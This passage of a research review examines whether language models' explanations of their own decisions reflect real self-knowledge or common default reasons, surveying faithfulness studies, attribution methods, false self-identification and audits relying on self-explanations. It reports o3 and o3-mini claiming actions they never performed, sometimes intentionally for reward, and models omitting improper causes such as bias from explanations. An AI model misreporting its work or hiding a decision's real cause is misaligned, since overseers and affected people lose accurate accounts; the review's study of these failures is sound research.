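The models' own explanations were better than another model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence of privileged access. But explanations from a model that had no information about the first one except its answer still gave around nine-tenths of the benefit. Not all of that shared benefit comes from a frequency prior, because both models had the same patient's details and could reason about them.

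Even the remaining tenth may not require introspection. The other model was explaining its own answer, which it may have reached through different beliefs about medicine. Song and colleagues' objection suggests that an explanation from a near copy might have worked just as well. Some models could also draw on the reasoning they had written before answering. The Gemma models, which had written none, had the smallest advantage.

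Between 5% and 15% of the explanations, depending on the model, led all five predictor models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures, which is familiar in ethics. But when the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve, so that principle cannot have determined its choice. Explanations helped least on dilemmas of this kind, where they removed 6.0% of the errors on average, compared with 42.8% for questions about diabetes.

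### Reports that follow the input

A model's report on its own activations should be compared with that of an outsider that sees only the input. Singh and colleagues argue that such a report shows privileged access only if the right answer cannot be worked out from the text. They reexamined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues that appeared to meet this condition. The experiment measured a model's activations while it read short descriptions of people's conduct, and sorted the descriptions into two groups by the result. The model was then given some labeled examples and labeled new ones with accuracy well above chance.

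The measurement, however, came from a probe trained to tell ethical from unethical conduct. A model could therefore get the labels right by judging the conduct, which is a far more familiar task than reading its own activations. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so that it measured something with no obvious meaning. The models' accuracy fell close to what they would have scored by always choosing the larger group. In another version, where the measurement did not come from ethical labels, small classifiers that saw only the input did about as well as the models.

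A classifier also beat a model in an experiment on whether models rely on what they know or on a false statement in the prompt. The models had to predict which of three levels their internal support for an answer would fall into. In one test, Gemma was right 48% of the time, while a classifier that saw little more than two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time.

The drop in accuracy after shuffling the labels shows that the models' original success did not require access to their activations. It does not prove that they have no such access, because shuffling also makes the task harder to learn from examples.

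Singh and colleagues also extended Lindsey's test of injected concepts by sometimes altering only the prompt, for instance by telling the model that it was obsessed with a topic. When the models could choose between "altered activations", "altered prompt" and "neither", they could not reliably tell the two changes apart. Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance and leaned toward "altered activations", while Gemma 3 27B strongly preferred "neither", so the default answer can differ between models.

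Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, separated a model's internal state more directly from the text that usually accompanies it. They fine-tuned small models to report the activation of a single neuron, and the models learned to do this accurately on new text. Then they replaced the neuron's value while keeping the text the same. For neurons in later layers, the reports mostly did not change to match the new value.

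Tang and colleagues call it causal bypass when a report relies on something correlated with the state instead of the state itself. For example, if a neuron is usually active in legal documents, a model can report a high value whenever the input is a legal document. Such reports vary from case to case and are usually right, so they don't look like default answers. But they still describe what is typical for the input, so they will be wrong whenever the state is unusual.

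Their remedy was to replace the neuron's value at random during training as well, and to reward the model for reporting the replacement:

$$\mathcal{L}=w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{natural}}+(1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{replaced}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{drift}}$$

The first two terms penalize errors on natural and replaced values, $w$ sets the balance between them, and the last term keeps the model's ordinary behavior from changing much. After this training, the models' reports matched the replaced values far better and remained accurate on natural ones. The advantage was largest on text unlike the training data, such as Bengali, where the old correlations were less reliable. But the models could not report on neurons or layers that the training had not covered, so they had learned to read particular values rather than to inspect themselves in general.

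### How much is left for the prior

A frequency prior cannot be the only source of self-explanations, because GPT-4o could not have used one to work out how much weight Macbeth gives to ceiling height. How much the prior contributes seems to depend on the task. Models show the most self-knowledge when the answer is short enough to compute internally or when training has stored a preference where the model can use it in its report. An outsider can often predict what would change a model's answer, or how the model tends to behave, at least as well as the model can.

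Training matters at least as much, since the same model can score close to the most-common-answer baseline before training in self-prediction and much higher afterward. Training can also make a model's self-reports less accurate for a time, as when Qwen's choices changed before its reports did. This problem would not show up in tests of the model's decisions or of its reports on familiar cases.

None of these experiments measured how common the wrong answers were, so they put limits on the prior's contribution without estimating it. Plunkett and colleagues' design could provide an estimate. For each attribute, the weight that a fine-tuned model reports, $\tilde w_i$, could be split into a part that follows the weight it really uses, $\hat w_i$, and a part that follows what the untuned model reports, $w_i^{0}$:

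$$\tilde w_i=a\,\hat w_i+b\,w_i^{0}+\varepsilon_i$$

The last term is the remaining error. If $b$ is clearly above zero, the model still leans toward ordinary preferences after it has stopped acting on them. If $b$ is near zero, its mistakes are mostly noise. Plunkett and colleagues have published their data, so researchers could check this without a new experiment.

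## Comparing stated reasons with measured influence

Plunkett and colleagues knew what their models preferred because they had drawn the preferences at random. For most decisions, researchers do not have this knowledge, so they have to measure what influenced the decision before they can judge the model's explanation of it. Feature attribution methods measure how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. These methods can also make errors, so a mismatch between their results and the explanation does not prove that the explanation is wrong.

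### Ways to measure influence and what they get wrong

The simplest way to measure influence is to remove or change one part of the input and run the model again. If the model rejects a loan applicant but approves the same application with the debt removed, the debt affected the decision. But the result depends on the size and kind of change. A slightly smaller debt may make no difference, and a blank in its place may confuse the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that models can answer the same prompt differently on different runs, react to a missing comma, or refuse to answer when the text looks unnatural. Repeated runs and harmless control edits can show how much of a measured effect comes from these other causes.

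Removal also misses a cause when the remaining causes are enough to produce the same decision. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) gives the example of a Portuguese request for notifications about calendar events. A model that sorts such requests chose a calendar label with probability 0.9999, and deleting any single word did not change the decision.

Gradients are a cheaper alternative. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes when an input number changes very slightly. It can be zero for an important input if the output has already reached its maximum. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, get around this by adding up the gradients on the way from a neutral baseline $x'$ to the real input $x$:

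$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+t(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

Here $F$ is the output, such as the probability of rejection, and $x_i$ is one of the input numbers. The scores for all inputs add up to $F(x)-F(x')$. They depend on the baseline $x'$, and a neutral loan application is hard to define. With text, the path also passes through blends of words that no real input contains.

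The methods can disagree even when they all work as intended. Suppose a model rejects anyone with high debt or low income, so that $F=\min(1,d+l)$, where $d$ and $l$ are 1 if the problem is present and 0 if it is not. For an applicant with both problems, the scores are:

| Method | High debt | Low income |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the factor and measure the drop in $F$ | 0 | 0 |
| Keep only that factor and measure $F$ | 1 | 1 |
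| Gradient at the actual file | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, starting from a file with neither problem | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the model said it had rejected the applicant because of high debt, most people would accept that explanation, but it would fail a removal test for faithfulness.

Researchers can instead look inside the network with circuit tracing. Using transcoders, as Macar and colleagues did with Gemma, they follow which features activate which others on a single prompt, and switch some off to check the result. This comes closest to showing how the model computed its answer. But Anthropic says that its tracing captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, so a trace can miss real causes. Earlier methods also explained less than researchers had hoped. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers studied a transformer's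 attention patterns to see how it worked, and others then disputed whether attention explains anything.

### From single words to whole concepts

The first comparisons with self-explanations were about individual words. In 2023, Huang and colleagues had ChatGPT score how much each word in a film review had contributed to its own verdict. In deletion tests, its scores did about as well as standard attribution methods, although the two differed on which words mattered. That difference therefore did not show that ChatGPT's scores were wrong. In 2024, Madsen and colleagues checked models' explanations against their behavior, for example by asking a model to edit a text so that its answer would change and then giving it the edited text. The results varied with the model, the task and the type of explanation.

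Explanations usually mention ideas such as a person's age, not single words. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, therefore had GPT-4o rewrite questions so that only one concept $C$ changed or disappeared. They defined the causal effect of a concept as

$$\text{CE}(x,C)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{C}'|}\sum_{c'\in\mathcal{C}'}D_{\text{KL}}\big(P(Y\mid x_{c\to c'})\,\|\,P(Y\mid x)\big)$$

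where $\mathcal{C}'$ is the set of alternative values and $x_{c\to c'}$ is the question with the concept changed from $c$ to $c'$. $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how much the distribution of answers $Y$ changes, and is zero if it stays the same. They also measured how often the model's explanations implied that the concept had mattered. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two scores across the concepts in a question.

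In their opening example, GPT-3.5 chose between two applicants for a nursing job and preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. With the genders swapped, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations never mentioned gender. In one, it cited the younger woman's problem-solving skills, and in another, the older woman's age and experience. These are ordinary reasons for hiring someone, and the model gave whichever ones fit the applicant it had chosen.

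The main tests used 30 ambiguous questions about social stereotypes and 30 medical exam questions. Faithfulness on the stereotype questions was 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 0.56 for GPT-4o, and 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the medical questions, it was 0.50, 0.34, and 0.30, respectively. The uncertainty is too large to rank the models, but on the stereotype questions both GPT models consistently mentioned what the people were doing and left out their social identity, regardless of how much each had influenced the answer. When asked which of two men at a bake sale was incompetent, GPT-4o always mentioned their tasks, which had an effect of 0.03, but never that one was rich and the other poor, which had an effect of 0.64.

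A frequency prior would produce explanations like these, giving the same kinds of reasons regardless of what influenced the answer, but so would training that discourages models from talking about stereotypes. The training explanation is less plausible for a medical question about a young woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice. Claude's explanations never mentioned her mental state on arrival, which had the largest effect of any concept (0.32), but always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. Vital signs sound like a typical medical reason, but Matton and colleagues did not measure how typical any of the reasons were. The models had also been told to reason step by step as they answered, rather than being asked afterwards to explain their answers.

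### Which factor mattered most

Asking for a ranking makes the comparison easier to score. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had four models, each with and without reasoning, choose between pairs of drugs, policies or software products. Each option had four attributes, such as safety, graded low, medium or high. From thousands of choices, they estimated how heavily each model weighed each attribute:

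$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_{f}\beta_f\,d_f$$

Here $p$ is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is A's advantage on attribute $f$, and $\beta_f$ is the attribute's weight. The driver of the predicted choice is the attribute with the largest contribution $\beta_f d_f$ toward that choice.

These equations predicted 80% of new choices, but the attribute the model named as most important matched the estimated driver only 61% of the time. Freedman and Toni then examined 314 mismatches. Removing the estimated driver changed the choice in 59% of them, and removing the named attribute changed it in 36%. The named attributes therefore often affected the choice, but less often than the estimated drivers did.

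Mismatches were most common (42%) when the top two attributes contributed about equally and least common (11%) when one contributed far more. A frequency prior would produce this pattern, but so would measurement error, since the estimated ranking is least reliable when two attributes are close. Freedman and Toni do not report whether the wrongly named attributes were the ones people usually cite, which would help distinguish these explanations.

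*Necessary or Sufficient?* (Pawar, Ramanayake et al., 2026) tested more recent models: three Claude models, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and GPT-5.4 at four levels of reasoning effort. The models matched invented clients with financial advisors or rated how risky a prompt was, and picked the top three factors in their decisions from a fixed list. The paper defines a factor's necessity as how often changing it changes the decision, and its sufficiency as how often the decision stays the same when the other changeable factors are removed.

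On average, the models' rankings correlated with necessity at 0.35 for advisors and 0.43 for risk ratings, and with sufficiency at 0.35 for advisors and 0.58 for risk ratings. In about 58% of the advisor cases, a factor that the model had left out scored higher than the weakest one it had named. That figure overstates the problem because the comparison takes the best of 15 unnamed factors, each scored on only three runs, so one of them will often outscore the weakest named factor by chance. As a group, the three named factors had slightly higher necessity than the three strongest unnamed ones (0.584 against 0.561).

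In the risk ratings, jailbreak attempts (efforts to talk a model out of its rules) may have been a default answer. The models cited them more often than any other risk, although harmful requests and requests for illegal advice affected the ratings more. In the advisor task, the factors that models cited most often also had the most influence, with a correlation of 0.90 between citations and necessity. This agreement is equally consistent with a frequency prior and with self-knowledge.

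Pawar and colleagues also found that replacing the top-ranked risk with a very different one changed the rating 71% of the time, while replacing it with another example of the same risk still changed the rating 31% of the time. Some of a factor's measured influence is therefore sensitivity to its wording.

### Edits that should change the answer

A model can also explain its answer by saying what would have changed it. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten Llama and Qwen models to classify a text, edit it as little as possible so that their answer would change, and then classify the edited version. An edit counts as faithful if the answer changes. The models judged whether film reviews were positive or negative and, for pairs of sentences, whether one followed from the other.

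Larger models did much better. On film reviews, the flip rate rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest, averaged over three ways of prompting. But a model can pass this test without identifying what drove its own judgment. Changing "dull" to "engaging" would change almost any reader's verdict, so information about how people judge reviews can be enough.

One prompt had the model list the words behind its answer before editing the text. This brought the edits closer to human judgment, raising the share that fell on passages human annotators had marked as evidence from about 40% to 46% on average. Kalyvas and colleagues write that it also made the explanations less faithful, but their results on this are mixed. The flip rate fell in 9 of 20 comparisons, and its average went from 62% to 63%. The drop was clearest in the three largest Qwen models, where the flip rate fell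 on both tasks. In the largest, it fell from 94% to 83% on film reviews. For these models at least, asking for reasons first seems to have shifted the edits toward passages people would point to and away from those that influenced the model's answer.

### Training a model to report causes

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used attribution results as training data. They trained models to answer three kinds of question: what kind of text activates an internal feature, how replacing part of the activations affects the output, and how removing a hint from the prompt affects it.

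The hint question is the closest to an ordinary "why" question. Hints such as "Hint: A" changed the answers of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in roughly half of the examples. Before training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time, so its default answer was in effect that the hint made no difference. After training, it correctly predicted both whether its answer would change and what it would become in 83% of cases. A Llama model given the same training about Qwen did so in 58%.

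Li and colleagues take this gap as evidence of privileged access, but their results on features suggest that similarity between the models may be enough to explain it. Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 when describing its own features, while two closely related models scored 77 and a Qwen model scored 70 on the same features. The trained models also describe their original versions rather than their current ones. Even so, training moved Qwen away from its default of "no change", as it did in Ferrara's experiment.

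### How Claude adds two numbers

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a case in which a common explanation replaces the true one. When Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, it uses two paths in parallel. One estimates the sum, the other computes the last digit exactly, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the one, and add the tens. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people wrote, but had to learn to do arithmetic internally without such guidance.

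This is strong evidence that Claude's explanation did not come from the computation. The explanation is about as common as an explanation can be, and any other model or any ten-year-old could have given it without seeing Claude do the sum. Few people would have described the parallel method in writing, so it would have had almost no probability in the prior.

This example is limited evidence of a frequency prior. The explanation is partly right, since Claude does work out the last digit from 6 and 9 and invents only the carrying. Claude may also have taken the question as asking how such sums are done, which is what people usually want to know. And a single kind of sum cannot show that Claude's explanations follow whichever method is most common. A better test would include sums that people usually do differently, such as 99 + 47, where many would add 100 and subtract 1. If Claude's explanation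 switched to that shortcut while its internal method stayed the same, that would be strong evidence of a frequency prior.

### Measuring the prior itself

The studies so far compare what a model says with what influenced it. To test for a prior, researchers also need to know what the model would say with no information about the case. They could ask several other models how much each factor matters when a lender decides on a loan, without showing them the application or the decision. The models could answer in weights that add up to 100, the format *A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) uses for economic topics in news articles.

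Here is an invented example, with all weights scaled to add up to one:

| Factor | Measured influence | Stated importance | Prior from other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Credit history | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Postcode | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Job tenure | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The stated importance correlates with the measured influence at −0.91 and with the prior at 0.99. The model's explanation is almost exactly what other models would have said without seeing the application, and nearly the reverse of what drove the decision. Splitting the stated importance between measured influence and the prior, as suggested earlier for the random-preference experiment, also gives a weight of about 0.02 on the measured influence and 0.99 on the prior.

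Four factors are far too few for a real test, especially since the influence and the prior are correlated at −0.92 here. Researchers would need many applications in which different factors drove the decision. The prior stays the same from one application to the next, so they can check whether the stated importance changes when the influence does. If postcode's influence dropped from 0.50 to 0.05 and the model still gave the same weights, it would be repeating a fixed list that doesn't depend on what drove the decision.

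Postcode is also an awkward choice because it can stand in for race. Developers may have trained models not to cite it, in which case the other models would leave it out too, and the "prior" would partly measure the effect of that training. Adding a harmless but unusual factor, such as the day of the week the application arrived, would help separate this from the effect of a factor being rarely cited. Researchers should also show the application to some of the other models to check whether the explanation could come from reasoning about the file.

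No published study seems to have made this full comparison. The closest is *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (AlMarri, Ravaut and colleagues, 2025), which tested four small open models on predicting bankruptcies, loan repayments and the expiry of professional licenses. It measured each feature's influence with SHAP, which reveals the features in different orders and averages how much the prediction changes when that feature is revealed. The researchers also asked each model whether a feature's impact was positive, neutral or negative. On average, the answers matched the SHAP results for 25% to 57% of features, depending on the model and the prompt, compared with 33% for guessing. AlMarri and colleagues attribute the mismatches to "lexical priors", meaning that a feature name like "profit" suggests an answer by itself.

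However, they showed the models only a feature's name and asked about the prediction task, not about any decision the model had made. The answers therefore belong in the prior column of the table, not under stated importance. The study shows that a model's general beliefs about a task can differ from what drives its predictions, which is a precondition for the loan example. The wording may have added to the mismatch, because a model could call profit "positive" for being good for the company even when the task was to predict bankruptcy. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) collected a short explanation with each loan prediction. It reports that these explanations often disagreed with SHAP, but it did not compare them with what other models would expect.

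*Strangers to Themselves* tested whether models can predict how often they do things like give in to pushback, though not whether they can explain why. Models saw the exact test questions and made predictions about themselves, then about "capable AI agents in general". A model's predictions about itself correlated with its real behavior at 0.24, its predictions about AI in general at 0.28, and other models' predictions about themselves at 0.35. A model's account of its own behavior was therefore no more useful than a general one for predicting what it would do.

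A forecasting study provides an example of such general answers. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, asked models to name in advance the questions on which their forecasts would disagree, then compared these with the disagreements in the finished forecasts. The two lists overlapped less than they would have if the questions had been shuffled between them at random. For one basketball game, the model expected the forecasts to differ over whether free throws would be decisive, which could apply to almost any game. One actual disagreement was over whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in a game on March 7.

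In this example, the default answer is vaguer than the real one, which is full of detail. A tendency toward concrete defaults would predict the opposite. But the forecasts could contain details that nobody would think of beforehand, so some of the gap comes from when the question was asked. A factor that every forecast treats the same way doesn't count as a disagreement, even if it decides the result. The models may therefore have been right about what mattered and wrong only about where their forecasts would differ.

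## Deployed models and audits that rely on self-explanations

Outside experiments, people rarely know what caused a model's behavior, so they usually don't notice when the model explains it wrongly. A model's name is an exception, because anyone can check it. Models learn their names in post-training or read them in the prompt. When neither provides a clear answer, the name a model gives shows what it falls back on.

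### Models that give another model's name

In December 2024, DeepSeek released V3, a model that identified itself as ChatGPT and, according to TechCrunch's *Why DeepSeek’s new AI model thinks it’s ChatGPT* (2024), as a version of GPT-4 from 2023. A frequency prior would explain this, because people wrote about ChatGPT more than any other AI assistant. V3 could also have learned the name from ChatGPT's own outputs, if DeepSeek trained on them. The explanations overlap, since copied conversations would also make the name common in the training data, but they differ in whether the name is common in text generally or only in DeepSeek's data.

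Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that 7 of 27 models made false claims about their identity. They attribute this to hallucination rather than copying because these models' outputs did not resemble those of the models they claimed to be. This is good evidence that the developers had not simply renamed someone else's model, but weaker evidence against training on another model's outputs, since a model could learn a name from some copied conversations without adopting the rest of the style.

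The language of the question helps separate the two causes. Li, Zhuang and colleagues mention that Google's Gemini Pro claimed to be Wenxin, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, when users asked in Chinese. In *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in reply to one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek in reply to another. If these models had learned a false name by copying one other model, they should usually give the same name in every language. A name that changes with the language fits a frequency prior better, because Chinese text mentions different chatbots than text in other languages does.

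Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a more likely case of copying. In the same survey, it answered "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. The name ChatGPT is probably more common than Claude in ordinary text, so a general prior should have favored ChatGPT. According to the survey, Anthropic has accused Moonshot and two other companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models.

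Post-training can replace a default name quickly. In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (2026) questioned 16 models indirectly, for example by asking what a museum label would say about who made them. Most false answers named Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Kimi K2.5 directly claimed a false identity in 61% of conversations, but its successor, K2.6, did so in 11%. Between two versions of Alibaba's Qwen, the rate fell from 74% to 14%. Web text probably did not change enough between versions to explain these drops. The exact rates are uncertain because another model judged the answers and did not always separate direct claims from role play.

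In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic correctly named their own model family in 314 of 320 trials. None gave its exact model name, which would have been too new to appear often in the training text.

The largest collection of false names comes from computer security. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) set up decoy servers that asked attacking AI agents to name the model they ran on. Across 15 models, the agents gave 16,925 names, and 49% were correct. Only 1% belonged to another of the 15 models, while 18% belonged to older, discontinued models. Thirteen of the 15 models falsely named the same version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once, and 12 named GPT-4o.

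Pasquini and colleagues suggest that these names are either common in the training data or traces of training on other models' outputs. The first explanation fits the preference for older models, which people have had longer to write about. But many of the false names were probably not sincere reports, because the servers rejected many names and asked again, which gave agents a reason to try anything that might work. One agent running Claude Sonnet 5 gave six names of older models from three companies before it gave its own. The first name given was true in 76% of runs. The false names were also more varied than the "apple" guesses, with 452 different names in all.

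### Invented actions

In 2025, the research organization Transluce reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 claimed to have done things on a laptop, although it had none. Users also reported that o3 claimed to have made phone calls or to have spent a weekend reading a document it had processed in seconds.

These could be default answers, since a person might well give them if asked how they did the same work. The claim about the weekend is the best example because it gains the model nothing. No user will believe it, and reading slowly is no more impressive than reading quickly. Nothing in the conversation suggests a weekend either, so the detail probably comes from what people usually write about reading long documents.

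The claims about the laptop and the phone calls may have another cause. A model can earn a higher reward in training by claiming work it has not done, if the grader cannot check. Halstead and Westover describe requests that o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, could not carry out but claimed to have completed. Its written reasoning often showed that the deception was intentional. A model that knows it has not done the task does not lack information about itself, so a frequency prior cannot be the reason for the false claim, though the prior could still determine the claim's details.

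If rewards are responsible for the invented actions, these should appear mostly where they make the work look more thorough, whereas a prior should also produce them where they are useless or embarrassing. The anecdotes about o3 include both kinds, but nobody has counted how many there are of each. These anecdotes are also the best examples of concrete defaults in deployed models, but they may overrepresent such defaults, because people remember and share a story about an imaginary laptop more readily than a vague claim to have "analyzed the data".

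### How developers and auditors use self-explanations

Despite these problems, developers have started building self-explanations into their checks. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents a method for training models to report when they have broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. OpenAI calls the method an early proof of concept, so it does not yet treat the reports as reliable evidence.

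*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* reports results for a version of GPT-5 on five tests of hallucination. The model hallucinated and admitted it in 39.2% of cases, and hallucinated without admitting it in 2.9%. It neither hallucinated nor confessed in 42.2%, and confessed to a hallucination that had not happened in 11%. So it admitted about 93% of its hallucinations and falsely confessed in about 21% of the cases where it had made none. The article also notes that models won't confess to behavior they don't know is wrong. A similar problem arises when a model's report omits an improper cause of its behavior, and good results on hallucinations don't show that confessions would reveal that cause.

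Anthropic uses activation readers when it debugs its own models. Šekrst and Geld recount how an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes treated an English-speaking user as Russian. The descriptions of its activations also pointed to a Russian user, although nothing in the prompt did. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts but not the answers. In another case, Claude ignored a tool's result and repeated an earlier answer. The descriptions mentioned a stored answer, and circuit tracing confirmed it.

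According to Šekrst and Geld, Anthropic looks for themes that recur across these descriptions instead of trusting single claims, and checks findings with other methods before relying on them. They worry that regulators who know only the public announcement will be less careful, and might treat a description as testimony or the lack of an incriminating description as proof of innocence.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether someone who reads such descriptions can tell a true account of a conversation from a false one that changes one or two of its claims. A score of 0% meant that the evidence did not help, and 100% meant a perfect ranking. A judge model scored 12% with the descriptions for a small Qwen model, about 25% with those for a small Gemma model, and 92% to 100% with the conversation itself. Other readers of the Qwen descriptions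 scored 58% to 74% when they only had to match an account to the right conversation. The descriptions therefore conveyed the topic much better than the details.

An auditor can usually read the conversation, so descriptions of activations are most useful when they identify causes that the conversation does not reveal. Denamganaï tested one such cause, a hint planted in the prompt. A probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had caused the answer, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

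The same problem arises when a model explains decisions about people, who have more at stake. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that explanations could help developers, regulators and the people affected to understand and contest automated decisions. But they add that unfaithful explanations are unsafe to act on, and that explanations alone are not enough when a system makes important decisions without a human. They recommend treating explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as accounts of how the model reached its decision.

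A developer's interview with a model about its preferences or well-being would be harder to check than any of these. The developer has no file to change and often no agreed measurement to compare the answer with. If post-training has taught the model a standard answer, asking again will mostly reproduce it.

### An audit of 1,000 decisions

Suppose a model rejects 1,000 loan applications. In 900 cases the cause is low income, and in the other 100 it is something improper, such as the applicant's surname. If its explanation is always "low income", it is right 90% of the time but wrong in all 100 cases an auditor is looking for.

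Reading more explanations does not help. A random sample of fifty files would have a 99.5% chance of including at least one improper rejection, but the auditor would find an ordinary reason in every file and might conclude that the problem does not exist.

The table compares this model with two others. The second model's explanations cite the improper cause in 20% of the cases where it applies and in 1% of the rest. The third model's explanations cite an improper cause, when it applies, as often as the GPT-5 version acknowledged hallucinations. The last two columns give the probability that a rejection was improper, which is 10% before anyone asks for an explanation.

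| How the model explains | Explanations that are right | Improper cases it reveals | False admissions | Chance of an improper cause after an admission | Chance after an ordinary reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names low income | 90% | 0 | 0 | no admissions | 10% |
| Rarely admits an improper cause | 91% | 20 | 9 | 69% | 8% |
| Readily admits an improper cause | 81% | 93 | 186 | 33% | 1% |

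The third model has the least accurate explanations but is by far the most useful to the auditor, who could find 93 of the 100 improper rejections by checking 279 files. An auditor who chose a model by the accuracy of its explanations would pick one of the other two. An audit should therefore measure how often a model names the improper cause when it applies and when it does not.

The first model's explanations contain no information about individual cases, so when it gives an ordinary reason, the chance of an improper cause stays at 10%. The second model's ordinary reasons are only slightly more informative. It rarely admits to an improper cause, but its admissions are worth taking seriously.

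### When several explanations agree

An auditor might ask for the same explanation twenty times, or ask five different models, and trust the answer that most of them give. Agreement is evidence only if the explanations would have disagreed had the common cause been wrong. If $A$ is the event that they all name low income, then

$$\frac{P(\text{income}\mid A)}{P(\text{improper}\mid A)}=\frac{900}{100}\times\frac{P(A\mid \text{income})}{P(A\mid \text{improper})}$$

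Suppose that all five models name low income whenever it is the cause, and that each wrongly names it in 20% of the improper cases. If they make these mistakes independently, all five will be wrong in only 0.032% of those cases, and their agreement multiplies the odds that low income was the cause by 3,125. If they share a prior and all name low income in 95% of the improper cases, their agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.05, which raises the probability from 90% to 90.5%.

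Models from different companies share defaults, as when 13 of the 15 models on the decoy servers gave the same false name. Amplifying found something similar when it asked three models to choose software vendors. Two of the models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, come from Chinese companies, and the third is Claude Sonnet 5. Vendors that mainly serve China received 0.7% to 1.8% of each model's choices when the models were asked in English, and 19.8% to 30.5% when they were asked in Chinese. These are recommendations, not self-explanations, and a Chinese speaker may need a different vendor. Still, an auditor who asked all three models only in English would have mistaken a shared tendency for independent agreement.

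Repeated samples from one model share even more, since they come from the same network. Agreement over twenty samples helped sort the answers of activation oracles, but it cannot reveal a mistake the model makes every time. Rare answers may be more useful than the majority answer. Suppose the model names the improper cause in 10% of its explanations of each improper case. A majority vote over twenty explanations would almost never find that cause, but it would appear in at least one of them in 88% of improper cases. If the model also names it in 1% of its explanations of ordinary cases, it would appear at least once in twenty explanations in 18% of those cases. The auditor would have to check many false alarms but would miss few improper rejections.

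### Why readers may accept the common reason

A default explanation is more harmful if readers find it convincing. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite two studies from 2026 in which people often found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. One of the studies suggests that such explanations may make it harder for people to notice a model's mistakes.

These findings do not show which features of an explanation persuade people. The human ratings behind *Verbalized Sampling*, described earlier, are more direct evidence about the effect of familiarity, because raters tended to prefer the more typical of two equally correct answers, although they were not judging self-explanations. The effect of concreteness is less clear. A concrete reason may seem better supported, but it also gives the reader something to check. For example, "your debt is too high" is easier to disprove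 than "your overall profile was weak".

An experiment could test how readers respond to common and concrete reasons by giving them explanations of the same decision that vary the two qualities separately. Some of the reasons should be false. The experiment should measure how often readers ask for a further check, since an auditor can find a reason convincing and still verify it.

### What auditors can do about it

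The first remedy is to measure the default by asking for likely reasons without showing the file, as described earlier. An auditor can also ask why another model might have made the same decision. If the explanation of the real decision is the same, it adds little to what the auditor could have guessed. A further test is to ask "why" in another language. The decision has already happened, so a reason that changes with the language cannot simply be a report of its cause. However, the reason could still be a default in both languages if it stays the same.

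The decoy servers show that knowing the defaults can help. Pasquini and colleagues listed the names that agents often gave falsely, then took the first valid name that was not on the list. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for the first name given. They seem to have drawn at least part of the list from the same runs, so the rule might do a little worse on new ones. The rule also could not recognize a real Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because that name is on the list. Common reasons should likewise count for less, but they may still be right. An auditor who ignored every mention of low income would mostly be discarding true explanations.

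Auditors can also include cases with a known cause. For example, they could add 50 applications that the model rejects only because of the surname, after confirming that it accepts the same applications with other names. If the explanations never mention the surname, the model probably cites it in fewer than 6% of such cases, and an ordinary reason is almost no evidence about what caused the other rejections. If the explanations mention the surname in 40 of the 50 cases, and never mention it when it wasn't the cause, an ordinary reason lowers the chance of an improper cause from 10% to about 2%.

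These rates apply only to causes like the planted one. A surname that the auditors add may be more noticeable than a bias the model learned in training, and a model that reports one may not report the other. Auditors should plant several kinds of cause and choose their questions using only some of them, so that they can test the method on the rest.

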